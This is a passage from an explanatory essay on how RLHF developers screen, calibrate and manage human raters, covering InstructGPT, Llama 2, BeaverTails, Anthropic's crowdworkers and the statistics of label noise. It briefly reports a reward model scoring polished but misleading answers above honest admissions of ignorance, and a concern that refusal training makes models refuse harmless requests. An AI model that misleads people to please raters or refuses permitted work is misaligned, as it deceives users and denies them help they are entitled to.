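Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters on the same tasks, which costs more than the single label per comparison that the 2020 team usually collected. A more serious problem for calibration is that the method infers the truth from the raters' own answers, so it treats a habit that most of them share as correct. If most of the 2019 raters preferred copied sentences, the method would have scored them as accurate and given lower scores to anyone who penalised copying. Gold items written by the researchers could have exposed the habit if the researchers had thought to include examples of it. The method can therefore find careless raters without taking more of the researchers' time, but a developer that wants raters to follow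 its own standard still has to supply some answers.

### InstructGPT's screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the screening test OpenAI used to choose about 40 raters for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Raters on OpenAI's earlier projects had mostly judged summaries, but the new ones would work on whatever customers had typed into its system, including some controversial or sensitive requests. OpenAI said it wanted raters who were good at spotting potentially harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It recruited candidates through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and judged them on four criteria.

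| Criterion | What candidates did | How researchers judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive speech | Marked prompts and outputs as sensitive or not | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Ranking | Ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality | Agreement with researcher labels | 75% |
| Writing | Wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average of the researchers' marks, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
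| Range of knowledge | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Researchers' judgment | None |

"Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. The researchers wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive speech about many kinds of people, but they could not legally hire contractors on the basis of demographics. For the last criterion, they therefore asked candidates about their knowledge instead and relied on their self-reports.

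The cutoffs were soft because the researchers made the final selection subjectively, using anonymized data and looking for people who did well on all four criteria. They could accept someone who narrowly missed a cutoff but knew a subject that the rest of the team didn't. As a result, nobody can tell from the cutoffs alone who would have passed, or how applying them strictly would have changed the make-up of the team.

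The two 75% thresholds may have differed a lot in difficulty. The difficulty of the flagging threshold depends on how many test items were sensitive. A candidate who flagged nothing would score 50% and fail if half the items were sensitive, but would score 80% and pass if only a fifth were. Only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data carried a sensitive-content label, so a candidate could have passed a test drawn from ordinary prompts without flagging anything. The researchers presumably added many more sensitive prompts to the test.

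How hard it was to reach 75% agreement on rankings depends on how the researchers counted agreement, which the paper doesn't explain. Two people ranking four outputs at random would produce the same order only one time in 24, so 75% agreement on whole rankings would be nearly impossible on subjective tasks. The researchers probably split each ranking into its six pairs, and guessing would match half of them on average. Even then, 75% was a demanding target. The raters OpenAI hired later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

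Candidates who passed then went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, much as in the 2020 project.

### Trials and tests on other projects

The WebGPT team screened prospective raters with a paid trial of a few hours and read the work they produced. This suited the task because each comparison took about ten minutes, as raters had to check which claims in each answer had support, and a 50-item test would have taken more than eight hours. A three-hour trial has room for about 18 comparisons. That is too few to measure a rater's agreement rate precisely, but a researcher who reads the annotations can see whether the rater has understood the instructions. The team had good reason to read closely, since five people went on to supply about half of all its data.

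Meta published the most precise pass marks. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the model of that name, candidates took a series of tests:

- A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style.
- A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and two pieces of writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the writing.
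- A test of 31 questions asked candidates to grade answers and to rank different answers to the same prompt. Meta first collected responses from several team members, and candidates passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26 questions.
- A writing test asked them to answer at least six of 18 prompts.

Matching on 27 of 31 questions is 87% agreement, well above the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other in 2020. Either Meta chose clearer questions than raters usually face, or it asked candidates to agree with the team more closely than team members may have agreed with each other. The paper doesn't describe how the team settled its own disagreements.

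It is also unclear who took these tests. Chalkidis thinks that perhaps only the people who wrote model answers did. However, Meta's researchers wrote that they were choosing annotators for their "different data collection tasks", and the 31-question test consisted of grading and ranking, so it is fairly likely that at least some of the people who compared outputs took it.

### How often a cutoff gets it wrong

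A short test measures a rater's true agreement rate only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how many items theirs contained, so take 50 as an illustration. With a strict cutoff of 75%, a candidate needs 38 matches. If p is the rate at which the candidate would match the key over a very long test, and the items are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum over k from 38 to 50 of C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

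where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items match. A candidate with a true rate of 70% passes 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% fails 19% of the time. Longer tests do better, but slowly.

| Items | Matches needed | 70% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 22% | 19% |
| 100 | 75 | 16% | 9% |
| 200 | 150 | 7% | 3% |

The quality of the raters hired also depends on who applies. If 70% and 80% raters apply in equal numbers, about a fifth of those who pass the 50-item test will be 70% raters. If 70% raters outnumber 80% raters three to one, they will make up 45% of those who pass. Retakes also weaken the test, because a 70% rater who takes two separate versions has a 40% chance of passing at least one.

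Requiring candidates to pass two tests screens out more weak candidates, but also more strong ones. If InstructGPT's flagging and ranking tests had each contained 50 items with strict cutoffs, and chance had affected the two scores independently, only 5% of candidates who average 70% on both tests would have passed both. But a third of those who average 80% would have failed at least one. Soft cutoffs make sense here because a researcher can look again at a candidate who just missed with a score of 37.

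The uncertainty is greater when the pairs come from rankings. Fifty pairs might come from only eight or nine rankings of four outputs, and a rater who misjudges one output will get several pairs wrong at once. Such a test provides less information than 50 separate comparisons, so its error rates are higher than those in the table.

Meta's 31-question test had a higher pass mark but fewer questions. Under the same assumptions, a candidate whose true rate of agreement with the team is 80% has a 23% chance of passing. The chance is about 50% for a candidate at 85% agreement and 81% for one at 90%. A company with plenty of applicants may accept rejecting some good candidates, since it loses little by turning them away, while a poor rater produces thousands of labels.

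### Who survives a screening process

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find people who could evaluate summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, so the 200 already had good records.

The qualification task began with a lesson on six qualities of a summary, such as whether it was grammatical, faithful to the article and focused on the most important information. Workers explained the instructions in their own words and then rated three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality. The researchers compared these ratings with their own. As an attention check, they put a highlighted instruction in the last document to ignore the task and select particular answers. Sixty-two people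 failed to follow it. Of the others, only those who made at most one mistake went on.

The next test was an endurance task that took about an hour. Workers read ten articles and scored four summaries of each, from 1 to 10, on how well they captured the important information. Everyone who finished the task passed. In a final task, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one appeared in the other.

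| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Began the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Accepted the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the final task within a week | 8 |

The first two tasks cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who passed both. The qualification standard was strict for such a short test. If all 18 yes-or-no answers counted, a worker with 90% accuracy would have had less than a 50% chance of passing. The endurance task did not check quality. One of the 12 had submitted most of the tasks in less time than a typical person needs to read the article. Removing that worker raised the group's agreement on the task (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.40 to 0.45.

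Screening did produce workers who agreed with each other. On the final task, the eight screened workers reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who met the basic entry requirements but had not been screened. On the endurance task, the workers agreed with each other more than three researchers who did the same task. The researchers' alpha was only 0.20, so an answer key for that task would have depended heavily on which of them wrote it.

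Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the workers were right, meaning whether they matched the median judgment of a group of experts. On 50 questions from the final task, they compared the screened workers with a group filtered afterwards from the 276. They filtered this group with MACE, a statistical method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates each worker's reliability from the labels alone. The screened workers were no more correct than the MACE group. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the experts' (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order), compared with 0.10 for the MACE group.

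The team considered its 95% intervals too wide to conclude anything about how closely either group's scores correlated with the experts'. The interval for the screened workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is surprisingly wide, since the standard formula for 50 independent questions gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31. Unless the questions overlapped a great deal, the evidence that the workers didn't follow the experts is somewhat stronger than the team claimed. The experts' scores also weren't just noise, since their alpha was 0.52 and three GPT models' scores on the same questions correlated with theirs at 0.73 to 0.83.

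The workers had matched the researchers almost perfectly on the qualification task, where they gave yes-or-no ratings of a summary's qualities. In the final task, however, they rated how much information two texts shared. A worker could easily pass the first task and still interpret the scale in the second differently from the experts. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a check on correctness alongside the endurance task, and advise others to base the preceding tests on the real annotation task.

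## Feedback between researchers and raters during collection

A screening test measures how well a rater's judgments match the researchers' on the day of the test. Over the following months, the model's outputs change, new raters join, and cases come up that the instructions don't cover. In the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues therefore kept checking and correcting their raters until the end.

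A change of schedule gave researchers and raters time to exchange feedback. The researchers sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained their models between batches, whereas in 2019 they had collected answers while the model was training.

### The 2020 process

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some gold-standard comparisons, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

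The written instructions left raters to learn a lot from this feedback. They listed six qualities of a good summary: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching the post's style. Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more, but there was no fixed rule for trading one off against another. The instructions described making these trade-offs as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

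One post shows why a rule would have been hard to write. In it, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. Summary B mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate because she never explicitly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The list ranks essence above accuracy, which favours A, but it doesn't specify how much inaccuracy is too much. Raters could only learn that by seeing what the researchers chose in similar cases.

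In the main phase, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. The raters then read the post and compared the summaries. The team paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, which removed one reason to rush.

About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used agreement on these questions as a crude measure of quality, and they could show raters where they had disagreed with each other. If 15% of a rater's 500 comparisons were shared, the measure would rest on 75 questions, making it slightly rougher than one based on WebGPT's set of about 100.

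A rater who learns that most colleagues chose the other summary may shift toward the majority, even when the researchers would have sided with the minority. The researchers therefore occasionally did the task themselves and measured how often each rater agreed with them. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the lowest performers. If they judged performance largely by agreement, a careful rater who consistently valued accuracy more than the researchers did would have looked much like a careless one.

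The research team ran a chat room where raters asked questions and discussed difficult comparisons among themselves. It also held office hours and occasionally arranged one-on-one video calls about disagreements. In a call, a rater could point out something the researcher had missed, though the researcher still decided which label was right.

### A confidence threshold for each rater

Raters used a nine-point confidence scale whose middle point meant indifference. Because people use such scales differently, the team calculated a separate threshold for each rater, above which it expected the rater's labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time on average.

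Take an invented rater whose record looks like this:

| Points from the middle of the scale | Share of the rater's labels | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 82% |
| 4 | 10% | 91% |

Across all the labels, this rater agrees with the researchers 73% of the time. Excluding the least confident group raises agreement to exactly 80%, so the threshold is two points from the middle, which 60% of the labels meet. A rater who marks almost every comparison three or four points from the middle might reach 80% only for labels four points from the middle.

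The team used the thresholds to filter the validation set, a group of comparisons held back from training, and not to decide which raters kept their jobs. It trained each reward model from three to ten random starting points and kept the version that best predicted the choices in part of this set. Filtering therefore made the team more likely to pick a reward model that reproduced the labels researchers would have endorsed. The team left low-confidence labels in the training data because removing them generally made the reward model less accurate.

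### Checking for drift

Raters' criteria can shift as they gain experience or as new people join, which Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. This drift matters because they trained each reward model on all the labels collected up to that point. The 10,790 comparisons used to train the first model still made up about a sixth of the roughly 64,700 used to train the last. The team also tightened its quality procedures over the project, so the older labels had been checked less strictly.

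Suppose raters changed their minds about one kind of comparison after the first sixth of the data. The reward model's training data would then contain five labels for the new choice for every one against it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would learn to score the newly preferred output higher by log 5, or about 1.6. It would learn the same difference if raters had never changed their minds and one in six had always disagreed with the rest.

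To detect drift, the team had raters in most batches compare human-written reference summaries with summaries from a model trained only on human-written ones. If raters' preference between the two changed from batch to batch, their criteria had probably changed too. The team found that this preference stayed roughly constant, within noise.

This check can catch a shift that researchers and raters share, which agreement rates would miss. If both groups came to like longer summaries, they would keep agreeing with each other, but their preference between the two kinds of summary would probably change. The check can miss changes that cancel out, as might happen if raters became stricter about accuracy but more tolerant of awkward writing. The comparison model also went through several versions during the project, so a change in the rate could reflect a better model rather than a change in the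 raters. If each batch contained 400 of these comparisons, the rate would have to move by about 7 percentage points between two batches to stand out from chance.

### How raters change the instructions

Raters influenced the instructions they followed. The 2020 team added a list of frequently asked questions based on those its first few raters had asked. In a separate task, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy. A summary with any detail that wasn't in the post could score at most 5, and one with no errors got 7, so it was unclear what a 6 could mean. The instructions referred raters confused about this to the list.

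OpenAI's InstructGPT team also revised its instructions to raters throughout the project, rewriting confusing or inconsistent passages. The team changed what raters recorded about each prompt as it worked out what it wanted to measure, so some prompts lack some kinds of labels.

The InstructGPT team also reversed its priorities between training and evaluation. For training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. Raters could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the topic was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the team suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

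Suppose a user asks how to get through a week on three hours of sleep a night. One answer is a detailed schedule of naps and caffeine. The other is a brief warning that the plan is unsafe, with suggestions for what to drop from the week. A rater would probably choose the schedule under the training instructions, but should probably choose the warning under the evaluation instructions, since this is health advice. The reward model learned from the training labels, so raters judged the final model by a different standard from the one used to train it.

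The team was looking at ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training too, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests, but worried that the model would then refuse harmless ones. Because the training instructions told raters to put helpfulness first, a rater's choice of the schedule is weak evidence that the rater cares more about help than about safety.

### BeaverTails and the 90% rule

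Researchers can also redesign the task when they and the raters cannot agree. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Peking University did this while building a public dataset of questions and answers with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the questions were meant to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A contractor, AIJet Data, supplied 70 full-time raters, chosen from about 200 candidates by a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

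At first, raters judged whether each question-answer pair was safe and ranked the answers in a single pass. Although the raters had passed the test, they and the researchers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looked like. Their disputes included whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful and how an assistant should handle sensitive topics such as marijuana legalization and gun control. The rankings were useful only if the safety labels were right, so the team had to discard a large part of the rankings.

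Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria had been too simple and split the work into two stages. In the first, raters checked each question-and-answer pair for 14 kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm and controversial politics, and called it safe only if they found none. In the second, they ranked the answers, with the safety labels already in place. Agreement in quality tests rose by about 15%. The team believes that turning its "rigid standards" into a series of yes-or-no questions helped.

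The guidelines also settled the disputed points. On political topics, neutral answers that gave both sides were safe, and strong opinions were unsafe. Factual errors counted only when they touched on personal safety, law or morality. A wholly wrong account of what happened on January 6, 2021 was safe, but wrong advice about eating salt was unsafe. Encouraging users to take part in demonstrations was listed under violence and incitement, so even a rater who considers peaceful protest an ordinary civic activity would have had to label such an answer unsafe. The rise in agreement doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about guns, drugs or protest, since raters only had to learn which answers were safe under the guidelines.

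Under the contract, AIJet's quality team reviewed each finished batch and passed it to the researchers, who checked at least 10% of it. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked, and at least two of them had to inspect a batch before rejecting it. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

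The new task design accounts for only part of that increase. If the 15% means percentage points, about 10 more points came from something else, perhaps the meetings or practice. AIJet also collected raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. Since these changes happened over the same two months without a comparison group, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

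Chance helps decide whether a batch near the cutoff passes. If the researchers checked 100 labels from a batch, a vendor with a true agreement rate of 88% would pass a third of the time, and one at 92% would pass about 82% of the time. A vendor at 65% would almost never pass, which fits the two weeks of rejections.

The larger of the team's two published datasets allows a rough check on how well the calibration worked. If each rater gives the researchers' answer on a yes-or-no label 90% of the time, with independent errors, two raters should agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of items. Raters agreed on the safety label 81.7% of the time, but they agreed on which of two answers was more harmless only 60.9% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.4%. By the same arithmetic, each rater gave the shared answer in these comparisons about three-quarters of the time. The calibration apparently worked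 for the yes-or-no label and much less well for the rankings, even though the rules always placed safe answers above unsafe ones.

Ji and colleagues say they didn't demand 100% agreement because it was unrealistic, would have been unprofitable for the vendor, and risked adding more of the research team's own biases to the data.

### Guessing what the client wants

AIJet's raters had no direct contact with the researchers, so any question or objection went through the company that employed them. Miceli and colleagues (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how annotation companies handle such questions. They visited two firms in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and people at other companies. The workers labeled images rather than rating chatbots, but they too had to apply a distant client's standard.

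People at both firms, and managers elsewhere, defined quality roughly as doing what the client expects. In Buenos Aires, annotators took questions to a reviewer, who could pass them up to a team leader, then a quality analyst, and finally the client. In Sofia, managers called annotators in for "alignment meetings" when their labels diverged. Workers in both places settled doubts more often by asking a superior than by discussing them with each other.

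In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to classify vehicles filmed at a gas station and let the team choose the categories. Annotators wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They also worried about what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. A reviewer remembered an earlier job where she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong, although she and the client had only read the same instructions differently.

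Most annotators called the labels self-evident and found clear instructions a relief, especially under tight deadlines. They did not feel that anyone was imposing meanings on them. Miceli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the client's power had led workers to see its categories as natural. A simpler explanation is that many of the labels were obvious, though this is less convincing for a project in Sofia, where annotators sorted faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories, including "Latino" and "Caucasian". The worker managing that project recalled that nobody had asked him any questions about it.

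His remark shows the limits of relying on raters' questions to improve instructions. Developers hear about cases that confuse raters, but not about cases that raters confidently get wrong or would rather not raise. Many of the Sofia annotators were refugees with limited English, and few workers at either firm knew what the labels were for.

The fieldwork probably overstates how hierarchical the industry is. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear chains of command and workers from vulnerable groups partly because they expected power to be easier to see there. OpenAI's raters could communicate more directly with researchers and seem to have liked it. In an anonymous survey of the InstructGPT raters, all 19 respondents said the instructions were clear, 17 thought the pay was fair, and some praised the researchers' communication. But only about half the team responded, and the survey could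 not include people OpenAI had turned away.

### Contracted raters at Google and xAI

Press reports about large companies describe a more distant relationship between researchers and raters. These reports rely mostly on leaked documents and the accounts of workers, who may be unusually dissatisfied.

Google let raters of Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot, grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The guidelines stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A contractor described workers as "scared, stressed, underpaid" and said that they often didn't know what was going on.

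The Communications Workers of America, a union, has published similar complaints from people at two of the contractors involved in such work, Telus and GlobalLogic. A writing evaluator at GlobalLogic described being "treated like a robot". The union campaigns for these workers, so it had reason to choose striking statements.

In 2025, more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Gemini and Google's AI search summaries lost their jobs without warning. Most worked through GlobalLogic, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation. Many of the workers believed the layoffs were a response to their complaints about pay, job security and working conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* (2025) reports that some had heard the reason was a "ramp-down" of their project. Both explanations could be true, and it is unclear from the published accounts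 which mattered more.

The guidelines for raters at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were politically contentious. The company told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider and described in BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. The training prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers were to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Musk describes the company's aim as truth, "whether politically correct or not".

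The Peking University team also told raters how to treat political topics, but it published its guidelines. Outsiders learned about xAI's guidelines from leaked documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A tutor who thought Grok's answer on feminism was accurate would have had to choose between the guidance and their own judgment, and someone who saw only the label could not tell which they had followed.

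Some xAI workers also encountered sexual material, including AI-generated images of child abuse, Business Insider reported in *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. In September 2025 the company laid off about 500 people, a third of its annotation team. It told them it was cutting generalist tutors to focus on specialists, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025).

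The layoffs are poor evidence that companies punish raters for disagreeing with guidelines, because the stated reason has nothing to do with dissent and the Google contractors who suspected retaliation had complained about their working conditions, not about how to rate answers. The researchers' own papers provide better evidence. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest performers, and Ji and colleagues sent back batches with too many labels they disagreed with, whether the raters had been careless or simply held a different view.

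## What selecting for agreement does to the labels and the trained model

Whether dismissing a rater improves the trained model depends on why that rater disagreed with the researchers. Careless mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but shared habits, such as the 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences, do not.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose careful raters would prefer output A to output B with probability p, and carelessness flips a share e of their labels at random. The reward model then sees A win with probability

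p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 90% and e is 20%, A wins 74% of the time. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still scores higher. Random flips cannot reverse the order unless they affect more than half the labels. When raters depart from the researchers' standard in the same way, p itself changes. If raters like copying and the researchers don't, p falls on the wrong side of 50% and the reward model learns the wrong order.

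Majority voting helps with only one of these problems, the raters' independent errors. In the 2020 summarization project, a vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers by five percentage points, close to what independent errors predict. If each rater gives the group's preferred answer 83% of the time, a vote of three raises the share of correct labels from 83% to 92% where the group and the researchers share a standard, but lowers it from 17% to 8% where their standards are opposite.

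High agreement can hide an error that annotators share. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how UCLA researchers sorted television shows by violence and focused on getting annotators to agree. They succeeded, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

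Raters might also make the same error even when they don't hold the same opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' state during a job and distort many labels in the same way.

### Why removing weak labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues kept low-confidence labels because they still improved the reward model, though they were less useful than confident ones. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement rates did not help. The team did not publish figures for these tests or explain the results.

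A larger set of less accurate labels can carry more information than a smaller set of more accurate ones. As a rule of thumb, if errors are random, n labels of accuracy a carry about as much information as n(2a − 1)² perfect ones. The signal depends on the margin over guessing, 2a − 1, while the random scatter hardly changes, so a developer needs four times as many labels if the margin is halved.

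If ten raters each label 1,000 comparisons, and eight are 85% accurate and two are 75% accurate, their labels together are worth about 4,360 perfect ones. Dismissing the weaker two raises average accuracy from 83% to 85%, but the remaining labels are worth only 3,920. Under this rule, a small number of weak raters lower the total worth of the labels only when their margin over guessing is less than half that of the others, which here means accuracy below about 68%.

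The same arithmetic supports the team's decision to collect one label for most comparisons. At 83% accuracy, 3,000 labels on separate comparisons are about as useful as 1,300 perfect ones. Using those 3,000 labels as three votes on each of 1,000 comparisons gives more accurate labels, but together they are only about as useful as 700 perfect ones.

None of this affects the finished reward model much. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from the 2020 project that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1%. At that rate, losing a tenth of the information would lower the accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which the team would have struggled to detect.

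The rule treats all comparisons as equally hard, so it can't fully explain the result for low-confidence labels. Raters are mostly unsure about close comparisons, and an even split on those is useful because it trains the reward model to score the two outputs about equally. Filtering out close comparisons leaves mainly clear wins, and the reward model may then exaggerate small differences.

A larger set of labels is better than a smaller, cleaner one only when the labeling errors are random. If the two weaker raters had both favored copying, keeping their labels would have steadily pushed the reward model toward favoring it too. The 2020 agreement rates showed no sign of a habit shared by most raters, so the team's result is poor evidence about what filtering would have done in 2019.

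### Adding errors on purpose

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by flipping labels in four public preference datasets, using four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The team called the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

That overstates the case, because a reward model that guessed would be right half the time. If peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% of the peak. A model at 79% of the peak would have kept only about a quarter of the peak's margin over guessing, while one at 95% would have kept more than four-fifths.

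Noise also pushed the reward models' predicted probabilities toward 50%, as the formula for p′ implies. Accuracy doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on which output scores higher. The shift may matter more once a developer uses the reward model to search for high-scoring outputs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used reward models to pick the best of several answers in tests with simulated raters. When the labels had no added noise, the chosen answers kept improving as the number of candidates grew. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that noise may be important for understanding how models learn from real people.

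### Anthropic's unfiltered raters

Anthropic trained an assistant in 2022 without selecting raters for agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Raters picked the more helpful reply in most conversations, but in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

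The researchers first invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, then reviewed the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well, and they found writing easier to check than labels. They hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset.

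The team had also tried agreement checks, which worked badly for conversations. Gold-standard items were hard to fit into open-ended chats, and the models changed often. When raters reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to choose between. Selecting on these scores would have favoured raters who stuck to easy subjects. The team also considered judging raters by how well they reviewed others' conversations, but those scores didn't match its own view of who wrote good conversations.

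Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 comparisons. Corrected for guessing, their agreement was 0.26, about half the 0.54 that OpenAI's team reached in 2020. Bai and colleagues, who reported the Anthropic figure, called it poor but suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

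The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging would produce this result, because a model trained on many thousands of labels can learn what raters have in common without copying each person's mistakes. The evidence is thin, though, because with 320 comparisons each agreement rate has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

The reward model also did well on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75% reported by another research group. This is better evidence than the finding that crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to professional writers' 57% of the time. Crowdworkers had also trained the assistant, so that finding mainly shows that it pleased people like its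 trainers.

Averaging did not remove every error. The reward model was confidently wrong on three of the researchers' comparisons, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The team thought the model got the worst example wrong partly because a person had written the bad answer, whereas the training data contained only model-written ones. But raters had a similar weakness and often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", although it didn't expect them to check facts closely. More labels from the same people would have repeated the mistake.

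Anthropic built a useful assistant despite low measured agreement, but this does not show that selecting for agreement is pointless. The company collected about 160,000 comparisons, compared with OpenAI's 65,000 in 2020, and used models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6.7 billion. It also filtered its data in another way, by discarding choices that raters marked with the weakest preference. The two companies' tasks differed too. Nobody trained the same assistant on labels from raters whom Anthropic had selected for agreement, so the project cannot be used to estimate what higher agreement would have added.

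### Choosing comparisons by agreement

Developers can also raise agreement by choosing which comparisons to keep. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 data that more than one person had labeled. In one comparison, all 22 people chose the same summary, while in another they split 11 to 11.

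Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced mix, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the mix was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. They also checked how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. "Factual consistency" means the summary matches the article.

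| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such cases may learn superficial signs of quality. The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. Averaged across the four qualities, however, the random set scored highest, at 0.63, while the mixed and highest-agreement sets tied at 0.57. The random set was similar in make-up to the mixed one, so the study provides little evidence on whether careful mixing works better than random selection.

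When people split evenly on a comparison, the recorded winner is close to random, whoever the raters are. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is therefore weak evidence about raters who disagree with researchers. The study does suggest a risk for developers who discard disputed comparisons to improve their agreement rate, because the reward model is then trained on fewer difficult trade-offs.

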